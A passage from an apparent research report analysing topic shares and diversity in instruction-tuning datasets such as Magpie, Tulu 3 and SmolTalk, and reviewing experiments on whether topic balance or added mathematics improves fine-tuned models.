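The skewed dataset scores better on all three measures of spread. The assumption about similarity exaggerates its lead on the Vendi score, since two algebra problems usually have more in common than an algebra problem and a poem. Still, the example shows that a dataset with a high spatial entropy, such as Magpie's 4.978, can have either a balanced or a skewed mix of topics.

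The published values are also puzzling. With natural logarithms, 5.023 corresponds to about 152 equally full cells out of 40,000, which is very few for a map that supposedly shows a broad spread of 20,000 points. The logarithms cannot be base 10, because even a perfectly uniform grid would then score only 4.6. The ranking may still be right, but the gap between Magpie and Infinity Instruct Subject is small, equivalent to about 5% more equally full cells if the logarithms are natural.

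LMSYS-Chat-1M, the only set of human requests in the comparison, scored lower on topic spread than both Magpie and Infinity Instruct Subject. A synthetic set with more spread than a user log may overrepresent subjects that people seldom ask about, so greater spread is not evidence of a closer match to users' requests.

### Published shares and their taggers

Papers report topic shares much less often than measures of spread. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) labelled two large fine-tuning datasets, Tulu 3 and SmolTalk, which both mix synthetic instructions with other material. They used the same tagger and the same 12 task categories for both, and found that Tulu 3 was 36% mathematics, 25% information seeking and 15% coding. SmolTalk was 23% mathematics and 13% coding.

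The researchers labelled the examples using Magpie's annotation prompts with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The original prompts cover only the first exchange of a conversation, so the researchers changed them to cover the whole conversation. They labelled at least 97% of the examples. Mathematics' share of Tulu 3 would be between 35% and 38% whether all or none of the unlabelled examples were mathematics.

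*MAmmoTH2* (2024) reports a much larger share of mathematics for WebInstruct, a dataset of questions and answers collected from web pages. Science, defined broadly to include mathematics, makes up 81.69% of the dataset, and mathematics makes up 68.36% "within this category". If that means a share of the science examples and not of the whole dataset, mathematics makes up about 56% of WebInstruct.

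The table combines these figures with the user logs described earlier and with Magpie-Pro.

| Dataset | Source of instructions | Tagger | Mathematics | Coding | Other large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT messages | Users | Automatic classifier | 3% | 4.2% | Tutoring and teaching, 10.2% |
| WildChat | Users | Automatic classifier | 6.1% | 6.7% | Writing, 61.9% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Users | Clustering | Not separate | 18% | Knowledge questions, including mathematics, 45% |
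| Magpie-Pro | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Under 12.5% | Not stated | Information seeking, over 50% |
| SmolTalk | Mixture | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 23% | 13% | Editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice, about 30% |
| Tulu 3 | Mixture | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 36% | 15% | Information seeking, 25% |
| WebInstruct | Web pages | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 56% or 68% | Not stated | All science, 82% |

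Only the rows for Tulu 3 and SmolTalk are directly comparable. With topics grouped into mathematics, coding and everything else, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two datasets is at least 0.013 nats. That is small compared with the maximum of 0.693, even though Tulu 3's share of mathematics is 13 percentage points higher. Divergences tend to look small unless two datasets have very different main topics.

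The figures for Tulu 3 also set an upper limit on its effective number of topics. Editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice together make up about 10%, which leaves about 14% for the remaining five categories. Entropy is highest if the shares within each group are equal, so Tulu 3 has at most about 6.5 effective topics out of 12. The same calculation for SmolTalk gives an upper limit of 10.6, but this limit is less informative because fewer individual shares are known.

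The amount of mathematics in Tulu 3 and SmolTalk does not show what a generator would write if left to choose its own topics. Tulu 3's developers started with existing collections, including WildChat and a large mathematics dataset, then had GPT-4o write more prompts in areas where they saw gaps, including mathematics. SmolTalk's developers added mathematics datasets to conversations made with Magpie's method and other synthetic sets. In WebInstruct, 87% of the examples come from exam-style questions, which probably explains most of the mathematics.

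These percentages count each conversation once, regardless of its number of turns. About 95% of Tulu 3's conversations have a single turn, while 70% of SmolTalk's have several. If SmolTalk's mathematics conversations have fewer turns than its others, mathematics makes up 23% of its conversations but a smaller share of its individual requests.

### How tagger errors change a share

A tagger can distort both the size of a topic and comparisons between datasets. Suppose it recognises a fraction s of the mathematics instructions and wrongly labels a fraction f of the others as mathematics. If the true share is p, the measured share will be

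sp + f(1 − p)

If a tagger identifies 90% of mathematics instructions (s) and mislabels 3% of other instructions as mathematics (f), a user log with 5% mathematics would appear to have 7.4%, because false positives from the many other instructions would outnumber the mathematics instructions it missed. A dataset with 50% mathematics would appear to have 46.5%, so the measured ratio between the two would be 6.3 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. A tagger's mistakes can therefore make a skewed dataset look closer to the reference, even when the same tagger labels both.

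An analyst can estimate s and f from a sample labeled by people, then solve the equation for p. The large differences in the table would probably remain after this correction. Only an improbably high false positive rate could turn a 6% share into Tulu 3's 36%. Smaller differences, such as the one between ChatGPT's 3% and WildChat's 6.1%, could come largely from the taggers and category definitions.

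### Magpie compared with human requests

Xu and colleagues found that information seeking accounted for over half of Magpie-Pro, followed by creative writing, advice seeking, planning and mathematics. The share of mathematics must therefore be below 12.5%, because it is the smallest of four categories that together make up less than half of the dataset.

That rules out a dataset dominated by mathematics, at least if the labels are roughly right. It does not show whether mathematics is overrepresented relative to users' requests, since the share could be 10%, above both WildChat's 6.1% and the 3% for ChatGPT, or 2%, below both. The category is also a task type, so a request to explain what a prime number is may be counted as information seeking instead of mathematics.

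Magpie-Pro's share of information-seeking requests is similar to that of AlpacaEval, which Xu and colleagues cite as evidence of what people ask for. It is also close to the share in the ChatGPT messages, 49% of which were requests for information or advice.

Information seeking makes up more than 50% of Magpie-Pro, while the two closest categories in WildChat, factual information and the analysis or explanation of decisions, add up to 19.9%. If the categories are equivalent, this difference alone makes the divergence at least 0.05 nats. Writing makes up 61.9% of WildChat but must be less than half of Magpie-Pro, since information seeking takes up more than half. Relative to WildChat's users, Magpie-Pro is most clearly skewed towards questions and away from writing.

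### Magpie datasets from other generators

Results for Llama-3 may not hold for other generators. Magpie-Align lists raw collections from nine models:

| Generator | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3 million |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1 million |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 1 million |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 50,000 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 3 million |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 1 million |
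| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 1 million |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 534,000 |
| Phi-3-Medium-Instruct | 1 million |

The list gives sizes but no topic shares, and there seem to be no published shares for the sets made with Llama-3.1, Qwen, Gemma or Phi. These sets use essentially the same method with different generators, so comparing their topic shares would show how much of the topic mix comes from the generator.

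Comparing the topics that different generators produce would take only about 1,000 labelled instructions per dataset. At that sample size, the margin of error for a topic with a 10% share would be about 1.9 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell whether a Qwen generator writes three times as much mathematics as a Llama one. The analyst would have to use the raw datasets, because the filtered versions also reflect choices about quality and length.

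### The missing InsTag count

There also appears to be no published InsTag analysis that gives exact topic shares for a freely generated dataset and finds mathematics to be the most common topic. Lu and colleagues tagged Alpaca and UltraChat when they introduced InsTag, but compared the datasets only by coverage and complexity.

Later projects have mostly used tags to choose data. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) describes tagging 650,000 instructions from WildChat and 52,000 from Alpaca in InsTag's style. The researchers grouped about 3,200 narrow tags into broader topics, kept four of those topics, including problem solving and creativity, and capped the number of instructions from each narrow tag. The 39,000 selected instructions were meant to be varied, so their topic shares would be a poor guide to those of the original datasets.

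*From Real to Synthetic* (2025) describes SynthQuestions, a synthetic dataset of a million instructions. The researchers used BERTopic to identify topics. They added source documents on mathematics and coding, then kept the highest-scoring instructions in each topic cluster. If mathematics makes up a large share of the dataset, that would partly reflect those two decisions.

Ma and colleagues compare synthetic instructions from Magpie with human instructions from LMSYS-Chat-1M, but their preprint contains no InsTag counts or topic shares for either source. The version published at the COLM conference in 2025 may differ.

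In a later paper from the same Tokyo laboratory, *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026) focus on generating better responses and give no topic counts in the main text. They cleaned the LMSYS-Chat-1M instructions more strictly than the earlier project did, removing repeated templates and personal information as well as duplicates. This left 250,333 English instructions, down from 453,889 in the earlier project. The stricter cleaning may have affected some topics more than others, so anyone who uses LMSYS-Chat-1M as a reference should say which version they counted.

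The closest available evidence is for Tulu 3. Djuhera and colleagues classified the dataset using Magpie's categories and found that mathematics was the largest, at 36%. Chen and colleagues ran InsTagger on the same dataset but used the tags to select training examples. Adding up their mathematical tags would show whether InsTag gives a similar share, though the result would still describe a mixture to which developers had deliberately added mathematics.

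## Whether broader topic coverage improves the fine-tuned model

Fine-tuned models often do better when their training data cover more subjects, but that does not show that a balanced dataset is better than a skewed one. A single instruction on a new subject increases coverage, while balance depends on how many instructions each subject has. To test balance properly, researchers would have to vary each subject's share of the instructions while keeping dataset size, instruction difficulty, and response quality and length the same. Few experiments come close, and most of those concern narrow tasks such as translation.

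### InsTag's 6,000 conversations

In 2023, Lu and colleagues used InsTag's tags to choose a small training set from a pool of 306,044 conversations. Their algorithm favours conversations with many tags but also covers as much of the vocabulary as it can:

1. Start with an empty selection.
2. Sort the pool by number of tags, largest first.
3. Begin a pass through the pool with an empty list of covered tags.
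4. Take each conversation in turn. If it has at least one tag that is not on the list, move it into the selection and add its tags to the list. Otherwise leave it in the pool.
5. Stop as soon as the selection reaches the required size.
6. If the pass ends before then, clear the list and begin another pass.

Suppose the pool has five conversations and the target is four. Conversation A has the tags algebra, proof, geometry and fractions. B has algebra, proof and geometry, C has poem and rhyme, D has only poem, and E has only recipe. The first pass selects A, C and E, and skips B and D because A and C already cover their tags. The second pass starts with an empty list of covered tags, so it selects B, which completes the four. The selection covers every tag but does not balance the subjects, since mathematics makes up two of the four selected conversations, compared with two of the five in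 the pool.

The 6,000 conversations selected from the real pool covered all 6,398 tags. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on them and called the result TagLM. It scored 6.44 on MT-Bench, against 6.39 for a version of Vicuna trained on 125,000 conversations. GPT-4 graded TagLM three times, giving scores of 6.49, 6.46 and 6.38, the last of which is slightly below Vicuna's.

| Model | Training conversations | Coding | Mathematics | Other six categories | Overall |
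|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TagLM | 6,000 | 3.55 | 2.93 | 7.51 | 6.44 |
| Vicuna | 125,000 | 3.25 | 2.60 | 7.54 | 6.39 |
| WizardLM | 70,000 | 4.00 | 3.75 | 7.18 | 6.35 |
| Alpaca | 52,000 | 2.35 | 1.05 | 5.48 | 4.53 |

TagLM's lead over Vicuna comes entirely from coding and mathematics. Each of those categories has only ten two-part questions, so a difference of 0.3 amounts to six marks across 20 answers. The result is still good evidence that fine-tuning on a few thousand well-chosen conversations can be as effective as using many more. It is weaker evidence about the effect of topic coverage, because the selected conversations had unusually many tags, and because TagLM's pool included UltraChat and Evol-Instruct data while Vicuna's training data came from ShareGPT.

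Lu and colleagues also compared whole datasets and found that those with wide coverage and many tags per request tended to produce the best open models on AlpacaEval. One of these datasets was OpenChat, which contains about 8,000 ShareGPT conversations with GPT-4. But the OpenChat model scored 5.22 on MT-Bench, lower than every other open model in their comparison except Alpaca. The apparent benefit of coverage therefore depends partly on the test.

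### Separating coverage from complexity

Two further experiments in the same study are more informative than the comparison with Vicuna, because all the training sets came from the same pool and had the same size. In one, Lu and colleagues built ten sets of 6,000 conversations. Each set covered every tag, but the average number of tags per conversation ranged from 6.7 to 16.6 across the sets. Scores generally rose with this average, although small differences in it had no clear effect. All ten sets scored higher than random samples, which averaged about 4.5 tags per conversation. Since all ten had full coverage, coverage can't explain the rise in scores among them. The cause could be complexity, as the researchers suggest, or length, since longer conversations collect more tags.

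The other experiment varied coverage and kept the average number of tags at about 5.0. For each set, the program first added conversations with new tags until it reached a target coverage, then filled the remaining places with conversations whose tags the set already had. MT-Bench scores rose with coverage but levelled off between 50% and 90%, a range that spans about 2,560 of the 6,398 tags. Random samples, which covered 71.9% of the tags, did about as well as the set with 70% coverage, so the selection procedure probably did not distort the scores much.

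Lu and colleagues suggest that the plateau arises because some tags add less new meaning than others. If a dataset already has the tag "software development", adding "C++ programming" contributes less than adding "information retrieval".

This experiment varied coverage rather than balance among topics. If every conversation added five new tags, a set could reach 90% coverage with about 1,150 conversations. The program would choose the other 4,850 without regard to subject, so half of them could be about mathematics. The topic shares may well have changed between sets, but nobody reported them. The experiment supports the modest conclusion that a dataset missing most kinds of request trains a worse general assistant.

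### Coverage and depth in Infinity Instruct

The makers of Infinity Instruct Subject used a different measure of coverage. *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* describes how they drew subsets of 20,000 instructions from their synthetic data, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on each, and tested the students on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. The subsets differed in two quantities:

coverage = log(number of occupied cells on the map)

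depth = log(number of tags) × loss

The map is the same one used for spatial entropy. The loss measures how badly the base model predicts the text, so a high loss suggests unfamiliar or difficult material. With natural logarithms, an instruction with four tags and a loss of 1.5 has a depth of about 2.1. An instruction with a single tag has a depth of zero because the logarithm of 1 is 0, so even a very hard proof would count as shallow if it were tagged only "mathematics".

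Scores rose with both coverage and depth. The researchers also fitted curves to the results and compared their R², the proportion of the variation in scores that a curve accounts for. They concluded that, with tens of thousands of examples, performance may be more sensitive to coverage than to depth. R² alone does not show this, because it measures how closely the points follow the curve, not how steep the curve is. Scores of 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 at three evenly spaced levels of coverage would give a perfect R² of 1 with hardly any improvement. If the subsets with wider coverage also tended to have greater depth, the separate fits for coverage and depth would partly measure the same thing.

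The experiment also does not show whether balance across topics improves the fine-tuned model. In the invented example used earlier to explain spatial entropy, a dataset with 70% mathematics occupied 260 cells and a perfectly balanced one occupied 120, so the skewed dataset has more coverage by the definition above.

In *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instructions through Data Synthesizing*, the conference version of the same work, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added a comparison between 50,000 random examples from the original seven-million-example pool and 50,000 from their selected seeds. Llama-3-8B scored 4.5 on AlpacaEval and 3.5 on Arena-Hard with the random examples, and 6.4 and 3.9 with the seeds. They had chosen seeds for rare tags, but also for having more than four tags and for being difficult for a model. Any of these criteria could explain the gain, which was small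 on Arena-Hard.

### Human-written instructions against Magpie's

Comparisons between whole datasets are closer to the choice developers face, but two well-known studies appear to contradict each other. Ma and colleagues found that human-written instructions from LMSYS-Chat-1M produced better student models than Magpie's synthetic ones. Xu and colleagues found that Magpie's data beat every public dataset they tried, including two made up of real conversations.

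Ma and colleagues' comparison is better controlled. They used Llama-3.1-8B as the student and matched the number of training pairs:

| Responder | Pairs in each set | MT-Bench with Magpie | MT-Bench with human-written instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B for both | 49,052 | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| Gemma-2-27B for both | 200,000 | 5.82 | 6.50 |
| 70B for Magpie, 405B for human-written | 300,000 | 6.40 | 6.54 |

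The last row mixes two differences, since the human-written instructions also had the larger responder. In the other rows the responder is the same, and Ma and colleagues conclude that the gap comes solely from the instructions. However, to reduce the human-written data to the right size, they had a language model score the responses and kept the highest-scoring pairs. For the first row, they kept the top 11% of about 453,000 pairs, while the Magpie set was a complete release of about 49,000. This selection could explain some of the 0.59 gap.

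Selection seems less important in the Gemma comparison. Gemma scored 6.40 when fine-tuned on the full human-written set, with no selection by score, and 5.82 when fine-tuned on Magpie, though the human-written set had more than twice as many pairs.

Even if the instructions explain the whole gap, topic balance may not, because the two kinds of instructions also differ in phrasing and difficulty. Ma and colleagues did not match the two sets by topic. Testing the effect of balance would require drawing both sets with the same shares of coding, mathematics, writing and other topics, then measuring how much of the gap remained.

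Their one exception shows how easily another feature of the data can decide the result. With OLMo-2-13B as the student, Magpie scored 6.85 and the human-written set 6.49, but the Magpie set contained multi-turn conversations, while the human-written set had only single exchanges. The human-written set scored higher on the first question of each MT-Bench pair (7.50 to 7.16) and much lower on the follow-up question (5.39 to 6.50).

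### The effect of the responder

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on several public datasets, each with its original responses. ShareGPT and WildChat contain real users' requests. The scores below are length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2 and ordinary win rates for Arena-Hard.

| Training data | Conversations | Responder | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 112,000 | ChatGPT | 9.7% | 6.5% |
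| WildChat | 652,000 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 14.6% | 8.7% |
| Magpie-Air, filtered | 300,000 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.7% | 14.9% |
| The same Magpie-Air instructions | 300,000 | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 15.0% | 13.7% |
| Magpie-Pro, filtered | 300,000 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 25.1% | 18.9% |

Magpie-Air beat WildChat by eight points on AlpacaEval 2 with less than half as many conversations. When Xu and colleagues had a Qwen model answer the same instructions, that lead shrank by about 95%, to 0.4 points, which is well within the margin of error. On Arena-Hard, most of the lead remained. They describe the loss as slight and conclude that Magpie's success depends little on which model writes the responses. That conclusion fits the Arena-Hard result but not the AlpacaEval 2 result.

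Ma and colleagues' baselines show an even larger effect. Llama-3.1-8B scored 4.15 on MT-Bench when fine-tuned on the original LMSYS-Chat-1M responses, with the best one chosen wherever an instruction had several, and 6.82 when fine-tuned on new responses from Llama-3.1-405B. The instructions came from the same log, so nearly all of the 2.67-point gain must come from the responses. When the instruction sets were equal in size and the same model wrote the responses, the largest difference between human-written and synthetic instructions was 0.68 points.

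Differences in the responses explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Xu and colleagues compared Magpie's instructions and modern responses with older instructions and older responses. Ma and colleagues paired both Magpie's instructions and human-written ones with responses from a modern model, and the human-written instructions gave better results. The tests also differed. More than half of the instructions in both AlpacaEval and Magpie-Pro are requests for information, whereas mathematics, coding and reasoning are three of MT-Bench's eight equal categories. How closely the training topics matched the test topics may have helped Magpie in one study and hurt it in the other. That would be a real effect of topic shares, but neither study isolates it.

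### Longer answers and the judge's taste

Language-model judges tend to give higher scores to longer answers, and student models learn to write answers about as long as those in their training data. Choosing topics that need long answers could therefore raise a student's score without making its answers more useful.

Magpie-Pro's filter favours the longest responses, so its results give a rough idea of how much response length affects win rates. Compared with training on 300,000 unfiltered pairs, training on the filtered data raised the ordinary AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 7.3 points, from 22.2% to 29.5%. The length-controlled win rate rose by 3.4 points, from 21.7% to 25.1%, so correcting for length removes about half of the apparent improvement.

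Response length also affects the comparison with WildChat. The version of Magpie-Air with Qwen's responses barely led WildChat on the length-controlled measure, but led by 15.6% to 10.6% on the ordinary win rate. MT-Bench does not correct for length, so length could have affected the results of both Lu and colleagues and Ma and colleagues.

### One responder for every instruction

To remove differences between responders, Li and colleagues (*From Macro to Micro*, AAAI 2026) collected 117,000 instructions from public datasets and replaced all the original responses with ones from a single 70-billion-parameter Llama model from NVIDIA. They then built training sets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 instruction-response pairs, usually at seven levels of diversity, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each.

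They controlled diversity by varying the number of topic clusters, InsTag-style tags, or distinct mid-frequency tokens, which carry much of a text's meaning. They applied each method first to the instructions and then to the responses. On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard combined, they compared each student with one trained on 10,000 random pairs, so a score of 50 meant equal performance. The table gives the change in score between the least and most diverse sets, estimated from a fitted line.

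| What varied | 10,000 pairs | 20,000 pairs | 30,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of instructions | +2.4 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| Tags of instructions | +4.9 | +3.8 | +2.1 |
| Tokens in instructions | −5.5 | −2.8 | −1.8 |
| Topics of responses | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Tags of responses | +3.6 | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| Tokens in responses | +5.4 | +6.7 | +10.1 |

Broader topic coverage slightly improved the fine-tuned model, but the benefit shrank as the training sets grew. Larger sets may already contain enough examples of each topic. Varied vocabulary in the responses had a larger effect than varied topics at every training set size. This is plausible because the model is trained to produce the responses and receives the instructions only as input.

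These experiments still do not compare balanced sets with skewed ones. At every level of diversity, Li and colleagues sampled as evenly as they could from the topics they included. A low-diversity set might have 1,000 pairs on each of 10 topics, and a high-diversity set 100 pairs on each of 100 topics. The effective number of topics rises from 10 to 100, but neither set has a dominant topic. The natural next comparison would be a set with 100 topics in which one topic makes up 70% of the pairs.

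The effect of diversity is also hard to isolate in this study. Among the sets of 10,000 pairs, average response length had a correlation of 0.73 with the score, higher than any measure of diversity. Li and colleagues therefore repeated one series with all responses at about 500 tokens, and the benefit of diversity remained. But that series varied the tokens in the responses rather than the topics, so it does not show whether the smaller benefit of varied topics would also remain.

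Self-BLEU, which measures how much each instruction's wording overlaps with the rest, was their best-correlated measure for instructions, at 0.42. They take this as support for varied instructions. But by their definition, a higher Self-BLEU means less variety, so the positive correlation suggests that instructions with more repetitive wording went with better scores. That would fit the negative results for tokens in instructions.

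The model that wrote all the training responses also judged the fine-tuned models. It reversed only 8% of GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts. Any bias toward its own style should have affected both sides of a comparison, since every fine-tuned model had learned from its responses, but it could still have favoured the models that imitated it most closely.

Diversity scores can also be poor guides for choosing data. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025) describes 53 training sets built with different selection methods and notes that such methods sometimes do worse than random selection. It proposes a score, NovelSum, that combines how much examples differ with how densely they fill a region of the embedding space. NovelSum tracked performance better than earlier scores, but like them it measures spread, so a dataset with a high score can still have a dominant topic.

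### Keeping the shares of the full dataset

In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) instead examined how far a training subset departs from the data it came from, in order to explain why choosing difficult examples often fails. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B on three sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations and common sense. They used five methods to select the hardest 1% to 75% of the training questions, for example those whose answers a model assigned the lowest probability. Random selection was consistently competitive with these methods and often beat them all.

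The researchers then clustered the full training set by embedding and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much each subset's cluster shares differed from those of the full set. Random subsets always had the lowest divergence. Across the six combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90, so subsets that differed more from the full set generally produced less accurate student models.

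This comes close to measuring how topic skew relates to performance, with the full dataset as the reference, but several things besides skew could contribute to the correlation. The high-divergence subsets also had the hardest questions, some of which may have had wrong answers. If the calculation pooled subsets of different sizes, the correlation would also partly reflect size, because 75% of a dataset is bound to resemble the whole more than 1% does. The embeddings came from the end of the full text, including the answer, so the clusters may not correspond to subjects.

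Pandia and colleagues tried selecting for coverage directly. To choose 1,000 examples, for instance, they would divide the data into 1,000 clusters and take one example from each. On the three question sets, this did about as well as random selection and only occasionally better. They had expected this because a random sample of a single kind of question already covers it well. On Tulu 3, a much more varied mixture, their method beat every other method when the subsets were small.

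The Tulu 3 result is some of the best evidence that coverage matters in a broad dataset, but it does not show that topics should have equal shares. Mathematics makes up 36% of Tulu 3, and a representative subset would keep about that share.

### Experiments that vary the shares alone

Outside general instruction data, a few researchers have varied each source's share of the training data while keeping the total amount fixed. Sood, Gardiner and Condell (2026), in *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, did this for meeting summaries. They built training mixtures of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 million tokens from five collections of transcripts, two of them very large (municipal meetings and parliamentary debates) and three small (two of project or design meetings and one of academic research meetings). At each size, a balanced version took 20% of its tokens from each collection, while a natural version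 took about 95% from the two large collections and only 1% to 2% from each small one. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on every mixture with the same settings.

At nearly every size, balancing improved the summaries of the three small kinds of meeting and slightly worsened those of the two large kinds. The small kinds improved because balancing greatly increased their share of the data. Academic meetings, the smallest collection, supplied about 397,000 tokens to the balanced mixture of 2 million and only 436,000 to the natural mixture of 32 million. A developer who kept the natural shares would need 16 times as much data overall to give the student about the same practice on academic meetings.

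To fill 20% of the largest mixture, Sood and colleagues had to repeat the smallest collection about 11 times, so the balanced version contained fewer different meetings. They also found that models trained separately on each small collection did worse than Mistral-7B without any fine-tuning. The models trained on mixtures evidently learned something about the rare meetings from the common ones, so removing data on a dominant subject can also hurt performance on the others.

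*AfriScience-MT*, a project on translating scientific texts into African languages, had a less favourable result for balance. *AfriScience-MT* (2026) reports an experiment with 5,792 training sentences in 11 scientific domains. If domain i has nᵢ sentences, the researchers drew from it in proportion to

nᵢ^(1/τ)

With τ = 1, each domain has its natural share, and as τ grows the shares approach equality. Two domains with 900 and 100 sentences would have shares of 90% and 10% at τ = 1, and 75% and 25% at τ = 2.

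Giving each domain an equal share of the data helped only the smallest few domains and made translation worse in most of the medium and large ones. The largest drop, in one domain of English-to-Hausa translation, was 8.3 points on chrF, a 100-point measure of how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. The researchers conclude that natural shares work better. In both experiments, balancing the domains improved results in small domains and worsened them in large ones. The size of the losses differed, perhaps because training on fewer different sentences harms a translation model more.

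*Everything in Moderation* (2026) includes a third test, on five kinds of reasoning puzzle. The researchers first gave a model very unequal amounts of the five kinds in mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. They then compared two fine-tuning mixtures, a remedial one with more of the kinds that had been scarce and one with equal amounts of all five.

| Kind of puzzle | Share in mid-training | Share in remedial fine-tuning | Accuracy after remedial mixture | Accuracy after equal mixture |
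|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphers | 22% | 19% | 54.5% | 54.6% |
| Operations | 9% | 25.5% | 73.7% | 73.0% |
| Logic | 1% | 29.5% | 34.9% | 34.6% |
| Counterfactual | 35% | 12.5% | 87.4% | 86.6% |
| Puzzles | 33% | 13.5% | 16.2% | 16.9% |

Raising logic from 20% to 29.5% of the fine-tuning data improved accuracy on logic by only 0.3 points, and accuracy on counterfactual questions rose slightly when their share was reduced. In another run, logic made up 3% of mid-training instead of 1%, and accuracy on logic after remedial fine-tuning was 40.9%. The other mid-training shares changed too, but this result suggests that earlier training had left gaps that a different fine-tuning mix could not close. The two fine-tuning mixes were fairly similar, so the experiment is weak evidence about datasets dominated by one subject.

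### The test's own mix of topics

Whether balance improves a model overall also depends on how the test weights each topic. If topic i makes up a share wᵢ of the test, and a new training mix changes the score on that topic by Δᵢ, the overall change is

Σᵢ wᵢΔᵢ

In the meetings study, the two large collections supply 1,104 of the 1,168 test meetings. Suppose, as an invented example, that balancing raised the score by 2 points on each of the three small kinds of meeting and lowered it by 0.5 on each of the two large ones. The average over the five kinds would rise by 1 point, but the average over all the meetings would fall by about 0.4. Because the two averages can move in opposite directions, Sood and colleagues report both.

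General chat tests have the same problem, but it is harder to see because their results are usually given as one overall score. Suppose a broader training mix makes a student 10 points better at coding and 2 points worse at everything else. Coding makes up about 6% of AlpacaEval and 57% of Arena-Hard, so the student's score would fall by about 1.3 points on AlpacaEval and rise by about 4.8 on Arena-Hard.

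Experiments on pre-training data, where developers have studied topic shares for longer, suggest that the best mix of topics is usually not an equal one. *Topic Over Source* (2025) reports that reducing one overrepresented topic, entertainment, raised average performance by 1.09 percentage points. *Organize the Web* (2025) reports a gain of 3.0 points from changing the shares of both topics and formats, such as tutorials or news articles. The researchers chose that mix to do well on two tests, MMLU, which consists of exam questions, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, but it also improved results on most of the other tests they tried. Fine-tuning uses far less data and starts from a model that has already learned a great deal, so gains of that size may not carry over.

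## What a larger share of mathematics does to the fine-tuned model

Adding mathematics to a dataset that contains little of it usually makes the fine-tuned model much better at mathematics. The effect on its other abilities is less predictable. Training only on mathematics badly damaged instruction following in some experiments and improved it in others. The form of the responses seems to explain more of this difference than the topic does.

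### Magpie's shortage of reasoning

Models fine-tuned on Magpie's data can do poorly on reasoning tests, which Xu and colleagues attributed to the shortage of reasoning instructions. To address this, they added the 150,000 mathematics, code and reasoning conversations mentioned earlier, which they call a "booster". They generated these with a system prompt that described the model as, for example, an assistant for mathematics problems, which made a mathematics question the likely next message from the user. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the 300,000 filtered Magpie-Pro conversations, with and without the booster.

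| Test | Without booster | With booster |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 47.92 | 63.08 |
| MMLU-Redux (exam questions, zero-shot) | 52.16 | 56.34 |
| MMLU (exam questions, with examples) | 64.25 | 65.65 |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 80.52 | 80.72 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 73.32 | 73.24 |
| ARC (school science) | 60.41 | 59.64 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 52.46 | 50.81 |

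The 15-point gain on GSM8K is far too large to be due to chance, but the 1.65-point loss on TruthfulQA could easily be, since that test has only 817 questions. The booster therefore did no clear harm on these tests, although none of them measures writing or conversation.

The booster also enlarged the dataset from 300,000 to 450,000 conversations, so both the share and the number of reasoning examples rose, and the experiment cannot show which mattered. A fairer test would keep the total at 300,000 and replace 100,000 general conversations with booster examples, which gives the same one-third share. Extra data of any kind probably would not have had the same effect as the booster, because a student trained on GenQA, a synthetic dataset of 6.47 million conversations, scored only 43.14 on GSM8K.

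More mathematics does not help at every stage of training. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that when synthetic mathematics prompts were added to the preference training data, mathematics scores did not improve and the average over all tests fell slightly.

### Three ways to lose other abilities

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 examples, of which 10,000 are mathematics. A developer can raise the share of mathematics to 50% by replacing 40,000 other examples, which leaves 50,000 on other topics. Adding 80,000 mathematics examples gives the same share but keeps all 90,000 of the others. If the fine-tuned model gets worse at writing only in the first case, the likely cause is the loss of writing examples.

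A student model can also get worse at other tasks even when the number of non-mathematics examples stays the same. One possible cause is forgetting, in which training on mathematics changes parameters the model was using for those tasks. Another is a change in response style. A model that has learned to answer everything with a long calculation may still be able to write a polite email, but produce one that doesn't follow the requested format.

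Forgetting and a change of style can have the same effect on a test score. Experiments that keep the questions the same but vary the responses help separate both from the effect of topic.

### Mathematics alone and in a mixture

An early study of these effects came from Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned LLaMA base models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on three datasets: extra solutions to GSM8K problems, programming tasks from Code Alpaca, and general conversations from ShareGPT. These are the results for the smallest model, with HumanEval as the coding test:

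| Training data | GSM8K | HumanEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 11.10 | 10.42 | 5.88 |
| Mathematics only | 49.10 | 6.71 | 2.53 |
| Code only | 4.51 | 18.40 | 4.30 |
| All three mixed | 47.53 | 14.63 | 5.76 |
| Code, then mathematics, then general | 31.39 | 15.85 | 5.72 |

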